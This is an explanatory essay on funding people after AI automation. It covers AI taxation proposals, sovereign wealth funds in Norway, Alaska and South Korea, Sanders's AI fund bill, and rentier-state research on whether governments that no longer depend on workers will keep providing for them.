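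Pillar One was meant for such countries. It would let them tax a quarter of the largest companies' profits above a 10% margin, divided according to where the sales took place. Suppose an AI company has $100 billion in revenue and $40 billion in profit. Its profit above the 10% margin would be $30 billion, so countries would share the right to tax $7.5 billion. A country with 1% of the sales could tax $75 million. At a 25% rate it would collect almost $19 million, or about 38 cents per person if it had 50 million people. The United States has helped stall the plan. In late October 2026, the participating countries asked the OECD for a plan to continue the work, according to Law360's *Countries Want OECD Plan To Tax Digital Economy*.

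### The UN tax convention

Many developing countries thought the OECD talks neglected their interests. African countries, led by Nigeria, pushed for a tax treaty under the United Nations instead, and negotiations began in 2025. The sixth round opened in Nairobi on November 30, 2026 and is due to end on December 10. Three more rounds are planned before the texts go to the General Assembly in September 2027. *The UN Tax Convention heads to Nairobi*, by the Center for Economic and Social Rights, reports that a revised draft of the main convention, released on November 16, left several of the most important questions open.

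A separate draft agreement on cross-border services would let countries tax foreign suppliers that have no local presence. The agreement covers services delivered online with minimal human involvement, including cloud computing, according to EY's *UN releases draft Framework Convention on International Tax Cooperation* (2026). AI models would seem to qualify. Countries could tax payments for these services up to a maximum rate, which the July 2026 draft left blank, or the supplier could choose instead to pay tax on a reasonable share of its profits.

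A UN model treaty defines such a share more precisely as 30% of local revenue multiplied by the company's profit margin. For the AI company with $100 million of sales in Kenya and a 40% margin, the taxable profit would be $12 million, and Kenya would collect 30% of that, or $3.6 million. A company that made a loss, as some leading AI companies do, would owe nothing under this option.

The draft is not clearly a good deal for a country with few tax treaties. It also covers digital services taxes, so signing could limit taxes the country is now free to set. In return, the supplier's home country would have to subtract the foreign tax from the company's tax bill there. ICTD expects this to make suppliers less likely to pass the tax on to local customers. But the United States has left the talks, so it would not have to do this for American AI companies. Seven other wealthy countries, including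 Japan and Britain, voted with it against the negotiating terms in 2024. Negotiators also have not decided whether the agreement would override existing treaties, which cover most of the trade in services.

### The case for a shared tax, and the temptation to defect

A tax that most countries charged at the same rate would avoid some of these problems. Companies could not escape it by booking profits elsewhere, and a home state would find it harder to punish 100 countries than one. Sharing the revenue would also help people in countries that lose export jobs to AI and have no winners at home to tax. Windfall Trust argues that AI companies owe something to the societies whose knowledge and public investment made their success possible. It proposes raising Pillar One's share from a quarter to as much as half, and the global minimum tax to perhaps 25%. By its rough estimate, the higher minimum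 would raise at least $400 billion more a year from large companies of all kinds. That is about $49 a year for each person alive.

However, the home state has little financial reason to agree. Suppose AI companies earn $1 trillion in profit and book 80% of it in a country with 5% of the world's people. At a 20% tax, that country collects $160 billion. If all countries pooled their revenue from the tax and divided it by population, that country would receive $10 billion. It might accept a much smaller pool in return for something it wanted, such as an end to other countries' digital services taxes. Pillar One included that exchange, and the United States supported the plan in 2021, but a later government can withdraw that support.

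Importing states could act without the home state, as Irwin and colleagues suggest with their "coalitions of the willing". Each member would tax AI sales to its own residents and could pay part of the money into a common fund. The United States could then try to split the coalition by offering members separate deals. Suppose the country in the revenue example sells the United States $5 billion of goods a year and faces a 10% tariff on them. An exemption would save its exporters and their customers $500 million a year, as much as the AI tax raises. A low-tax member might also leave to attract AI companies.

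Irwin and colleagues offer the European Union as a model because it passed its privacy law and its AI Act over American opposition. Those laws needed only a qualified majority of member states, but EU tax laws generally need all of them to agree. A proposed EU digital services tax failed in 2019 after Ireland, Sweden and Denmark objected.

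## Does public ownership of AI capital protect people better than taxing it?

Kenya cannot tax the profit that a foreign AI company makes from Kenyan customers, but it can buy shares in the company. A government that owns 1% of the shares receives 1% of every dividend, whether or not the company has an office in Nairobi. Many states already own shares through a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund whose returns finance public spending or payments to citizens. A state could also give shares to its citizens, a policy economists call universal basic capital. In either case, someone has to provide the shares or the money to buy them.

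### Five levels of control

*Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) ranks proposals for supporting people after full automation by how much control each gives citizens over the capital that produces their income.

1. **Philanthropy** gives them none. The owners of robots might support everyone else because each owner expects the others to shun anyone who doesn't. The payments could stop if a company moved away or the owners fell out, and Trammell and Ho know of nobody who proposes relying on this.
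2. **A basic income** gives citizens control only through their votes. If a company leaves the country, much of its tax goes with it, and a new government can cut the payments.
3. **A sovereign wealth fund** keeps receiving dividends wherever the company moves, and the state can vote as a shareholder. But a government that changes its mind can spend the fund or keep the returns.
4. **Universal basic capital** puts the shares in citizens' own names. They too receive dividends from a company that moves abroad. A government that wanted the shares back would have to take them from millions of people, though it could still tax the dividends heavily.
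5. **Capital with a kill switch** would give each citizen machines that he could shut down or even destroy. The owners could threaten to halt production, as strikers do today. A company could not safely move the machines abroad without their consent, and a government would have to disable the switches before seizing them.

Trammell and Ho include the last idea to show how far control could go, and they warn of immense risks. Someone who switched off a power station could cut off a hospital's electricity, and a hacker might cut off a whole country's.

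People may not need more control than a basic income provides. Rich countries already support many elderly and disabled people who do not work, and recipients of a basic income could buy shares if they wanted more security. But people might save too little or invest badly. Wide ownership could also protect everyone by keeping a few owners from becoming too powerful, and a large fund can invest and vote more cheaply than millions of small shareholders.

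Russia's experience supports the worry about people's choices. In 1992 the government began giving all citizens a voucher with a face value of 10,000 rubles, which they could exchange for shares in state companies. Prices were soaring and many people needed cash, so they sold their vouchers for a few dollars. Others put them into investment funds that collapsed. Managers and financiers ended up with many of the most valuable companies.

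A newer American program gives children investments that they generally can't cash out before turning 18. Under a 2025 law, the US Treasury puts $1,000 into an investment account for each American child born from 2025 through 2028. If that money earned 4.3% a year after inflation, it would grow to about $2,100 by age 18. Spending 4% of that each year would provide about $85.

### Shares and taxes

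A share without voting rights can work much like a tax. Under the rent tax in the earlier example, the state bears 21% of an investment's cost and takes 21% of what it earns, as a 21% shareholder would. The two differ when the company leaves. Suppose a company earning $40 billion a year moves to a country that takes 21% of its profit, and it pays the rest to its shareholders. If its old home state relied on a 21% tax, the state loses $8.4 billion a year. If the state owned 21% of the shares instead, it still receives 21% of the remaining $31.6 billion, or about $6.6 billion a year.

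One advantage of a tax over public ownership is that it also applies to companies founded later. If the best researchers at a company the state partly owns leave to start a rival in the same country, the state can tax the rival but owns none of it. A public fund has to keep buying shares in new companies, including private ones that may not want it as an investor.

Korinek and Lockwood argue that public shareholdings can bring in money without discouraging investment the way a yearly tax on capital would. That is true once the state owns the shares. But if it bought them with tax revenue, those taxes had their own drawbacks, and if it seized them, investors may fear that it will do so again.

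### The size of the fund

The fund a state needs per person is the yearly payment divided by the share of the fund it spends each year. To pay $5,000 from a 4% draw, it needs

$5,000 / 0.04 = $125,000 per person

or $6.25 trillion for a country of 50 million people. If that country has a GDP of $250 billion, as in the token tax example, the fund would have to be worth 25 years of its entire output. Even then, the payment would fall slightly short of the $15 a day that the cleaner in the opening example needed.

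Norway's experience suggests that a fund can sustain paying out about 4% of its value a year at most. Norway's fund earned an average of 4.3% a year after inflation and costs from 1998 to 2025, according to *Key figures* from Norges Bank Investment Management, the part of the central bank that runs the fund. At that return, a fund that paid out 5% a year would lose about a third of its purchasing power in 50 years.

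Norway's sovereign wealth fund has far more than $125,000 per person. It held 22,014 billion kroner at the end of September, according to NRK's *Negativ avkastning for oljefondet i tredje kvartal* (2026). That is about $2.5 trillion, or nearly $440,000 per Norwegian, at the exchange rate implied by Asharq Al-Awsat's *Norway Sovereign Wealth Fund Loses Over $30 Bn in 3rd Quarter* (2026). A 4% draw would give each person about $17,500.

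The Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation, or APFC (2026), reported that Alaska's Permanent Fund held $91.9 billion in June. That is about $124,000 per resident, almost exactly what a $5,000 payment requires. Yet Alaskans received $1,000 each this year, plus $200 for energy costs (*Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief*, 2026).

Both funds grew out of oil revenue. A country with a GDP of $5,000 per person that saved 5% of it every year and earned Norway's average return would need about 74 years to build a fund worth $125,000 per person. A country with a GDP of $50,000 per person would need 27 years.

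Today's AI companies are also worth too little to support the world's population. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, values half of the largest American AI companies at about $7 trillion. If everyone on Earth had an equal share of the full $14 trillion, each person would own about $1,700 and could draw $68 a year. The shares would have to become more than 70 times as valuable to pay everyone $5,000 a year. That might happen under transformative AI, which is the main reason to want the shares now.

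### Buying before AI succeeds

The share prices of AI companies already reflect much of their expected growth. According to The National, Nvidia's market value rose from less than $300 billion to more than $5 trillion in three years. A 1% stake would have cost a state less than $3 billion at the start of that period and would now cost more than $50 billion.

Suppose a share will be worth $200 if AI replaces most workers and $20 if it does not. While investors think the two outcomes equally likely, the share costs about $110, and a state that buys it gains 82% if AI does replace most workers. Once investors are 90% sure that it will, the share costs $182 and the state can gain only 10%. If a government waits until wages have collapsed, the shares will already cost nearly what they are worth.

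The government that buys early loses 82% of its investment if AI falls short of expectations, but its citizens then still have jobs and pay taxes. Korinek and Lockwood value public shareholdings for this reason, as insurance against uncertainty about how far AI will advance.

A state that buys AI capital could overpay. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) notes that American share prices in August were historically high relative to earnings, and that investment booms in canals, railways and the early internet ended in sharp falls. The state could spread its purchases over several years to avoid buying everything at the peak.

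How much a fund should invest in AI depends on its purpose. KMXT (2026) reports that an adviser told Alaskan lawmakers it would be "irresponsible" to put the whole Permanent Fund into an index of 500 large American companies, partly because seven closely related technology companies make up about a third of the index's value. That is good advice for a fund that has to pay for next year's schools. A population worried about losing its jobs to AI has more reason to own AI shares, because they should perform best when AI has hurt wages most.

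### Norway's rules and Alaska's

Norway's government puts its oil income into the fund, which invests only abroad to spread risk and limit Dutch disease. The finance ministry sets the overall strategy and the central bank manages the investments. Under a 2001 guideline, the government's average annual spending from the fund should not exceed the fund's expected return after inflation, which the government has estimated at 3% since 2017. The money pays for public services through the ordinary budget, and Norwegians don't receive a check.

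That guideline is a political commitment that a majority in parliament could abandon. It has lasted partly because Norway has other income. NBIM's *The investments* (2026) reports that shares made up 72% of the fund in the middle of 2026. If share prices halved, the fund would lose about 36%. Norway could borrow or raise taxes on wages while it waited for a recovery. A population that lived entirely on its fund would have to cut spending or sell shares while they were cheap.

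Alaska's constitution protects the principal of the Alaska Permanent Fund, which receives at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties. The legislature can spend the earnings by a simple majority, though a 2018 law limits the yearly draw to about 5% of the fund's recent average value. For decades the state paid dividends according to a formula set by law. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half the money for dividends, and the next year Alaska's supreme court ruled that each year's dividend depends on what the legislature approves, regardless of the formula.

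The dividend has had to compete with schools and roads for money ever since. The draw now supplies more than half of the state's general revenue, according to APFC (2025). This fiscal year the draw is $4 billion, or about $5,400 per resident, while dividends totaled about $700 million. Keithley (2026), in *The Friday column*, calculates that the formula would have paid about $3,900 a person instead of $1,200. He campaigns against the cuts, but his basic complaint is sound, because Alaska has no personal income tax and a smaller dividend takes the same $2,700 from a fisherman who earns $20,000 as from a surgeon who earns $500,000.

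Alaska's lawmakers have also neglected the fund's future by not transferring the estimated $1.5 billion that the principal needed last fiscal year to keep up with inflation. Over the five years to April 2026, the fund earned 6.7% a year, according to APFC's *Monthly Performance Report* (2026), but it needed 9.5% to cover a 5% draw and inflation. The fund's trustees want a constitutional amendment that would protect the whole fund from inflation but still leave the dividend to the legislature.

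Alaska's dividend does not seem to have stopped people from working. The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared Alaska with a weighted mix of other states that had resembled it before the payments began in 1982. They found no fall in the share of people with jobs, though the share working part-time rose by 1.8 percentage points. One likely reason is that Alaskans spent the money locally, which created work for others. We can't learn much from a payment of $1,000 or $2,000 about what people would do if they received enough to live on. But under transformative AI it would matter much less if they stopped working.

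### South Korea's Future Fund

In May 2026 the South Korean president's policy chief, Kim Yong-beom, proposed a "Universal Citizen Dividend" to share the chip industry's profits from AI. AsiaNews' *Govt policy chief calls for AI profit sharing* reports that Norway's fund inspired the idea. The country's main share index fell by as much as 5.1% before Kim explained that he meant sharing excess tax revenue from the boom, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Korea Roils Market by Floating ‘Citizen Dividend’ From AI* (2026). The president's office called the proposal Kim's personal view.

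The government then proposed a fund that would invest the money instead of paying a dividend. The fund would support large projects in chips, robotics and data centers, along with housing and job support for people in their twenties and thirties (Connor, 2026, *South Korea plans future fund fueled by chip boom*). Parliament passed the necessary budget on December 2, and The Korea Herald's *Future Fund expected to set sail with more than W200tr* (2026) puts the starting capital at 201.5 trillion won, about $150 billion. That is roughly $2,900 per South Korean, enough for a yearly payment of almost $120.

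Norway turns oil income into shares in foreign companies, which keep paying dividends if the oil price falls. South Korea plans to put much of its chip income back into chips and AI, so a chip slump would reduce both its tax revenue and the value of its projects. The plan would help South Koreans more if AI replaced their work while their chip companies stayed ahead of competitors.

### The Gulf's stakes in AI companies

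Gulf states have bought stakes in foreign AI companies. MGX, an investment company backed by Abu Dhabi, joined OpenAI's 2024 funding round and has also invested in xAI. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund invested in Anthropic in 2025. These states also host data centers, so they can earn money both from those and from AI companies' business elsewhere. However, minority stakes give them little control, and the United States could freeze those stakes in a dispute. Their rulers also decide how much of the return citizens receive.

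### Proposals for American public stakes

Before politicians began to discuss public ownership of AI, the US government had already taken stakes in more than a dozen companies, according to the American Action Forum, a center-right think tank. OpenAI proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" in April 2026. In June, Donald Trump spoke in favor of making the public partners in AI companies (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then reportedly suggested that leading AI companies each give 5% of their shares to a public fund (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*).

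Sanders's bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (U.S. Senate), would require AI companies to issue new shares to a public fund until the fund owned half of each company. It covers companies with more than $200 million a year in sales from AI models, data centers, AI chips or advanced robots. Those with other kinds of business would first have to split off their AI operations. Roll Call (2026) judged the bill unlikely to pass, and companies or their shareholders might challenge it as unconstitutional.

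Sanders's office expects an annual draw of 5% from the fund to provide more than $1,000 for each American. If Altman's 5% stake covered the same companies, the same draw would provide about $100 each. To pay each American $5,000 a year at a 4% draw, the fund would need about $43 trillion, six times the office's estimate of its value.

The fund might struggle to pay even $1,000. Young AI companies spend their money on growth and pay few dividends. If the companies paid out 1% of their value each year, the fund would receive $70 billion, or about $200 per American. To pay more, it would have to sell shares or use its votes to demand larger dividends, which would leave the companies with less to invest. Congress would also have to approve the spending and could send less to citizens, as Alaska's legislature has done.

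The bill's treatment of later share sales could do more damage. For every new share a company sold to investors, it would have to give the fund another one. Suppose a company sells $10 billion of new shares to build a data center. Half of any added value would go to the fund, so the data center would have to be worth at least $20 billion, or the existing private shareholders would lose money. The company would probably borrow instead or build less. The fund could avoid this problem by paying for its new shares, as an ordinary investor would.

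### The state as owner and regulator

A government that owns half of the AI industry would lose money by regulating it strictly. If a safety rule cut the value of the companies covered by Sanders's bill by 10%, the fund would lose $700 billion and could pay each American about $100 less a year. Voters who lived on the payments might oppose the rule. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that OpenAI and Anthropic may want the government as a shareholder partly as insurance against regulation and their own losses. The bill forbids using the fund to rescue failing companies, but Congress could rescue them with other money.

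Sanders tries to solve this by giving safety and workers' welfare priority over profit. A seven-member commission would choose the fund's representatives on company boards, and the bill would protect them from lawsuits for putting these goals first. This could make the companies safer, but it would also reduce the returns that people were supposed to live on. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* warns that government directors would create perverse incentives. Wilkins and Tucker (2026) reply in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* that critics overlook the civic benefits of public ownership.

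The larger danger is that one group of officials would gain influence over every leading AI company. The president would appoint the commissioners from lists drawn up by congressional leaders, and no more than four could belong to one party. These rules would restrain an ordinary president but might not stop one who also controlled Congress. A fund could own non-voting shares or let citizens vote its shares directly, but either option would give the state less power to make companies safer. Norway mostly avoids the problem by owning small stakes in thousands of foreign companies. A home state's government could similarly spread its holdings through a broad index fund.

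Governments can also invest badly. The Pacific island of Nauru grew rich from phosphate and had a trust fund worth more than A$1 billion around 1990. Its leaders spent heavily, borrowed against the fund and backed a London musical about Leonardo da Vinci that closed within weeks. By the mid-2000s, almost all the money and most of the phosphate were gone. The professional managers of Alaska's fund have done far better, but the fund still trailed a passive benchmark by about 4 percentage points a year over the three years to April, though it slightly beat the benchmark over five years.

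### States without money to invest

The countries that most need foreign shares are also the least able to afford them. If a country of 50 million people invests $1 billion and withdraws 4% a year, it gets 80 cents per person annually. The same $1 billion could build clinics or power stations, which might do more for people who have neither. Borrowing the money does not help if the state pays 9% interest and the shares return 7%, because the state then loses $20 million a year.

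A host state can ask for shares as payment. In the land example, the government of a country of 10 million people could charge a data center $175 million a year for cheap electricity. If it took that payment in shares for 20 years and earned 4.3% a year after inflation, it would have about $540 per person, enough to pay everyone $21 a year. If AI shares returned 20% a year, it would have about $3,300 per person and could pay everyone $130 a year.

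A state that imports AI has less to offer in return for shares. It could hope for a windfall clause, in which an AI company promises to give away part of any exceptional profits. Korinek and Lockwood describe these promises as voluntary, so people in that country would depend on the company's generosity unless the company had signed a contract they could enforce in its home state's courts.

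## Will governments that no longer depend on workers still provide for them?

Taxes on AI, public funds and leases on data center sites bring money to a government, which then decides whether people without wages get any of it. Most governments today have a financial reason to look after their citizens, because healthy, educated people earn more and pay more tax. If ten years of schooling cost the state $10,000 and raise a person's earnings by $2,000 a year for 40 years, a 30% tax on the extra earnings brings in $24,000, ignoring interest. If AI does the work and schooling no longer raises anyone's earnings, the state recovers none of the $10,000 through that tax.

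### Governments that live on oil

Oil has already freed some governments from depending on their citizens' work. Political scientists call a state that lives on rents, usually from oil, a rentier state. The economist Hossein Mahdavy gave the term its present meaning in a 1970 essay on Iran. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross 2001) quotes a later definition by Hazem Beblawi, in which foreigners pay the rents, the state receives them directly, and only a few people do the work that earns them. At times, oil has supplied more than half of government revenue in Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Libya and several of their neighbors.

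Ross describes three ways oil might keep a government that lives on it from having to answer to its people. The government can use oil money to keep taxes low and hand out favors, so fewer people demand a say in how it spends. It can also pay for more police and soldiers. Finally, growth based on oil may not bring the social changes, such as better education and more varied jobs, that tend to produce democracy.

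The argument about taxes draws on European history, in which kings who needed money had to bargain with parliaments. Ross notes that some people doubt it applies elsewhere. The political scientist John Waterbury found that heavy taxes in the Middle East had provoked revolts but little pressure for democracy.

### The intelligence curse

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine extend rentier-state theory to AI in their essay series The Intelligence Curse. They argue that governments and companies look after ordinary people because people bring in money and because they can threaten those institutions' hold on power by voting or revolting. AI that replaces labor would remove the financial reason everywhere, including in countries without oil.

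In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of government revenue in the average OECD country. Drago and Laine estimate that oil supplies about 30% of Norway's revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. If AI taxes rose to similar shares, they would take it as a sign that the curse had begun. They answer the objection that parents will always want human teachers by arguing that a government with no use for educated workers would have no incentive to fund schools. They also expect competition between states to discourage generosity, since a country that taxed its AI companies to support its people could fall behind one that did not.

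Rulers who live on oil revenue still need people to run the state. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) points out that citizens staff the security forces and the legal system, and that AI could replace them in those jobs too. A government might then no longer need its people for revenue or to keep order.

Drago and Laine think incentives shape societies in the long run, though they accept that laws and customs can resist an incentive for a long time. They cite the history of weapons. Bronze was scarce, so a small elite of charioteers could dominate a battlefield. Iron was plentiful enough to arm whole armies, and power became less concentrated once rulers needed ordinary men to fight.

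### Does oil prevent democracy?

Ross compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997 and concluded that oil and mineral wealth tended to make them less democratic. His later review, *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (2013), focuses on petroleum, which he thinks makes authoritarian governments last longer and increases some kinds of corruption.

Comparisons between countries can mislead, because Saudi Arabia and Sweden differ in much more than oil. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo therefore used data going back to 1800 to see whether individual countries became less democratic as their resource income grew. They found no such general tendency.

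Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, analyzed the same data and reached a different conclusion. Before 1918, no country produced even $100 worth of oil per person a year, so more than half of the period provides little evidence about oil. Foreign companies also kept most of the rents until the 1970s, when almost all oil-exporting governments in the developing world nationalized the industry or forced the companies to accept worse contracts. One study the paper cites estimates that governments' share of oil profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974.

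From 1940 to 1980, countries with and without significant oil became democratic at almost the same rate, about 1.7% a year. From 1981 to 2002, the rate rose to 3.7% for countries without oil but was 1.6% for oil producers. At those rates, a country without oil has a 53% chance of becoming democratic within 20 years, and an oil producer has a 27% chance.

Haber and Menaldo also examined 53 resource-reliant countries one by one and found only eight where democracy declined as resource income rose. Andersen and Ross reply that the effect of resource income can't be judged without a control group. Many oil states became more democratic after the 1970s, but other states democratized further and faster.

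Their reply is convincing on the timing, but the size of the effect is uncertain. An extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowers a country's democracy score over five years by one point out of 100 if the harm began after 1980, and by 4.7 points if it began after 1984.

Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, doubt that the pattern is global. Since the early 1980s, oil producers in Latin America have become democratic, while those in the Middle East have stayed autocratic. Smith and Waldner trace the apparent curse mainly to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. Some of these small states might not have survived as separate countries without oil, so the data include autocracies that exist partly because of oil. After correcting for this, Smith and Waldner find no evidence of a political curse. Brooks and Kurtz, in *Oil “Rents” and Political Development*, suggest that scholars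 may be further from a consensus than they were a decade earlier.

Andersen and Ross cite several studies finding that oil keeps autocracies in place but has no average effect on existing democracies. That is reassuring for people in established democracies whose work has lost its value, though none of those countries has relied almost entirely on oil.

### Institutions and the resource curse

A country can also grow rich without becoming democratic, or stay poor despite its resources. Mehlum, Moene and Torvik argue in *Institutions and the Resource Curse* that institutions determine whether resources help an economy grow. In their model, each business owner can either produce or try to grab rents, for instance through bribes and political connections. Let R be the total rents, P the total profits if all N owners produce, and q the ratio of a producer's share of the rents to a grabber's.

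If everyone produces, each owner earns (P + R)/N. An owner who switches to grabbing gives up his production profit and gets R/(q × N) instead. Nobody gains by switching as long as

q ≥ R / (R + P)

If a country has $10 million of rents and $90 million of profits, production holds up as long as producers get at least a tenth as much of the rents as grabbers, the people who live off political favors. That minimum rises to nine-tenths if rents are $90 million and profits are $10 million. If AI rents were much larger than all other profits, a country would need extremely good courts and officials to keep its ablest people from becoming grabbers.

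Mehlum and colleagues tested the idea on growth in 87 countries from 1965 to 1990, rating each country's institutions from 0 to 1. At a rating of 0.5, a country whose primary exports equaled 20% of its income grew about 0.7 percentage points a year more slowly than a similar country where they equaled 10%. The disadvantage disappeared above 0.93, which only 15 of the countries reached. For minerals alone, their estimates imply that it disappeared above about 0.6. When they left out African countries, the effect of institutions fell just short of the usual standard of statistical significance.

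When Norway found oil, it had been a stable democracy since 1905, with capable officials and a critical press. The Norwegian economist Steinar Holden, whom Drago and Laine quote, finds it hard to say how far other countries could copy Norway.

Botswana was one of the world's poorest countries at independence in 1966. Its government took control of mineral rights, held regular elections, and spent much of its diamond income on schools, clinics and roads. Diamonds came to supply about 40% of output, and Mehlum and colleagues report that Botswana had the world's fastest growth after 1965. But mines employ few people, and about a quarter of the workforce is unemployed. In 2024, during a slump in diamond sales, voters removed the party that had governed since independence, and it gave up power peacefully.

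### Oman and Equatorial Guinea

Some autocrats with oil have also provided for their people. *From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog, 2023) compares Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both countries were desperately poor in the 1970s, and each then had a single ruler for decades. Both earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 deaths per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, it fell from 263 to 109, and most people remained in abject poverty while the president's small circle kept the oil money.

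Irwin and colleagues argue for taxing AI before governments lose interest in their citizens. They list Oman among the rentier states where, they say, most citizens live in abject poverty, but its mortality figures make that description hard to accept.

Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to the threats each ruler faced. In the 1960s and 1970s, Marxist-led rebels in southern Oman wanted to overthrow the sultan and had a program that could attract other Omanis. The government fought them, but it also built schools and clinics to win people over. Oil revenue could pay for both soldiers and doctors and still leave the ruler plenty for himself.

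Their global test supports this account. In the 15 years after a movement of this kind appeared, secondary school enrollment in oil-rich countries rose to about 15 percentage points above the level expected without the threat. The results for primary schools were mixed. Separatist movements had no such effect, probably because better schools don't satisfy people who want their own country. Threats to governments without oil had no such effect either. Those governments had less money to spend on winning support.

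Transformative AI could make it even cheaper for governments to provide for people. If a country grew so rich that paying everyone $5,000 a year took only 1% of its income, a ruler would need very little goodwill to pay it. But Equatorial Guinea could also have afforded vaccines and clinics many times over, and a ruler who faces no pressure may not spend even the small amount that would keep children alive.

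### Who the Gulf monarchies leave out

Gulf citizens may be the closest example of a population that lives well even though the economy needs little of its work. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, about one resident in nine is a citizen. Foreigners build the towers, drive the taxis and run many of the companies. Most citizens with jobs work for the state, often for much more than a private employer would pay them, and they receive benefits such as free health care and help with housing.

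Protests have continued to bring concessions. When Omanis demonstrated for jobs in 2011, the sultan promised 50,000 new public positions and a monthly allowance for job seekers. But rulers can also withdraw what they give. In 2020, when oil prices collapsed, Saudi Arabia tripled its value-added tax to 15% and stopped a cost-of-living allowance for public employees.

The foreigners who do most of the work get few of these benefits. They rarely become citizens, and their right to stay usually depends on a job. If machines replace them, the government can send them home to countries that may also have lost export jobs to AI.

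A government can take away citizenship. Kuwait has revoked the citizenship of tens of thousands of people since 2024, many of them women who had gained it through marriage. Its emir suspended parliament the same year. In a country where machines do the work, removing a citizen leaves more money for the remaining citizens or the ruler.

The Gulf states' generosity also depends on their small populations. An oil income of $50 billion a year comes to about $143,000 per person for 350,000 citizens, which is roughly how many Qatar has. It comes to about $17,000 per person for three million people and $217 for Nigeria's 230 million. A small population does not guarantee generosity, though, since Equatorial Guinea has fewer people than Oman but provides less for them.

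### Votes without wages

Democracies also have reason to provide for people who do not work, because those people can vote. In reply to fears that humans will be disempowered, *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that the gains from automation must go somewhere, and that humans will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. *What is Work For?* (2026) describes theories in which displaced workers demand more public spending and support parties that favor redistribution. Rich democracies already spend heavily on retired and disabled people, who pay little tax on wages.

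Governments already support pensioners and disabled people who do not work, but they do so while workers hold power. A nurse who pays for other people's pensions expects to need one herself, and may be glad that her parents do not depend on her. She could also become disabled. A billionaire who owns data centers has much less reason to expect to live on a public payment. But people whose labor is no longer needed could be a large majority in a democracy, which disabled people have never been.

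Voters can win state support even when many of them have no work, as in South Africa. About a third of the country's workforce is unemployed, and the state pays grants to more than a third of the population. Yet its grant for unemployed adults is only about $20 a month, partly because the taxes come from a small number of people and companies. An AI boom could allow larger grants if the state could tax the income.

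Brazil provides evidence that governments respond to voters with little economic power. In the late 1990s it introduced voting machines that people who read poorly could use, so many more of their votes counted. The economist Thomas Fujiwara found that state governments then spent more on health care, and that fewer babies of less educated mothers were born underweight. These voters were poor, but most still worked, so the result doesn't show whether governments would respond to people whom employers no longer need.

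Mass unemployment can also destroy a democracy. Dorrell notes that German unemployment was just over 30% in 1933, when Hitler took power. But about a quarter of American workers were unemployed that year, and the United States later created public pensions and unemployment insurance under its existing constitution.

The greater danger is that a government stops letting voters remove it. When right-wing officers seized Berlin in March 1920, German workers held a general strike. Trains stopped, the city lost its electricity and water, and the coup collapsed within days. If AI ran the trains and power stations, citizens could not stop a coup this way. They might still vote generous payments into law, but they would have less power to defend the elections those payments depend on.

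### How AI differs from oil

The comparison with oil is too pessimistic in some ways and too optimistic in others. Oil did the most political damage in countries where the government owned it or controlled the income. Andersen and Ross found little harm while private foreign companies kept the rents. AI belongs mainly to private companies, so a government has to bargain with them for revenue, much as it once bargained with taxpayers. The government may then listen to a few companies instead of the population. Public ownership would reduce the companies' influence, but it would also make the money easier for an autocrat to use.

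Unlike an oil field, an AI company may be able to move much of its business elsewhere. This makes AI harder for a ruler to loot, but also harder to tax for the public's benefit. A host state that depends on one company might cut pensions rather than risk raising that company's taxes. Oil also runs out, and countries have tended to become more democratic after their oil production peaked. A government funded by AI would face no similar decline that forced it to depend on its people again.

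Competition could eliminate the rents. *How to Count AIs* cites work by Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib arguing that AI is not a natural monopoly. If many companies sell equally good AI, customers receive most of the gains through lower prices, and no single company has as much influence over the government. But the machines' owners must still earn a normal return. If machines do nearly all the work, that return could make up most of national income, and a government could tax it without depending on workers. Competition therefore reduces the companies' influence more than it reduces the incentive that worries Drago and Laine.

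AI could also let rulers use force without the obedient soldiers and police they have always needed. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, many of the soldiers he sent to parliament were reluctant to use force, and lawmakers voted down his order within hours. A ruler with armed drones might not face that reluctance. Drago and Laine think that surveillance would also let a ruler spot nearly every threat early, so they doubt that fear of revolt would produce many more cases like Oman's. Even where it did, they expect a ruler to return to repression once he could.

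*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues the opposite, that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long term. Outsiders can hack their systems, and a ruler cannot inspire loyalty in an AI agent or frighten it with prison. He would also face more unemployed citizens with reason to resent him. A dictator has good reason to worry about these threats, but not all of them would help the population. A foreign government or a faction in the army might take over his drones and need the people no more than he did.

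### Binding rulers to share income

Alaska has tried to protect its oil income from its politicians. In 1969 it earned $900 million from one sale of drilling leases, more than its budget, and spent the money quickly. In 1976 Alaskans amended their constitution to create the Permanent Fund. Kaznacheev (2026), in *From Oil Wells to Citizens’ Wealth*, argues that the fund's yearly dividend to residents then led them to guard it, because anyone who wanted to divert the money had to explain why to every Alaskan.

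This has worked much better for the fund than for the dividend. Voters could punish the politician who cut their dividend, but they could not make the legislature replace the money. Governor Bill Walker became unpopular after his 2016 veto of dividend money and dropped out of the 2018 election. His successor, Mike Dunleavy, had promised to restore the full payment of about $3,000, but the next dividend was $1,606.

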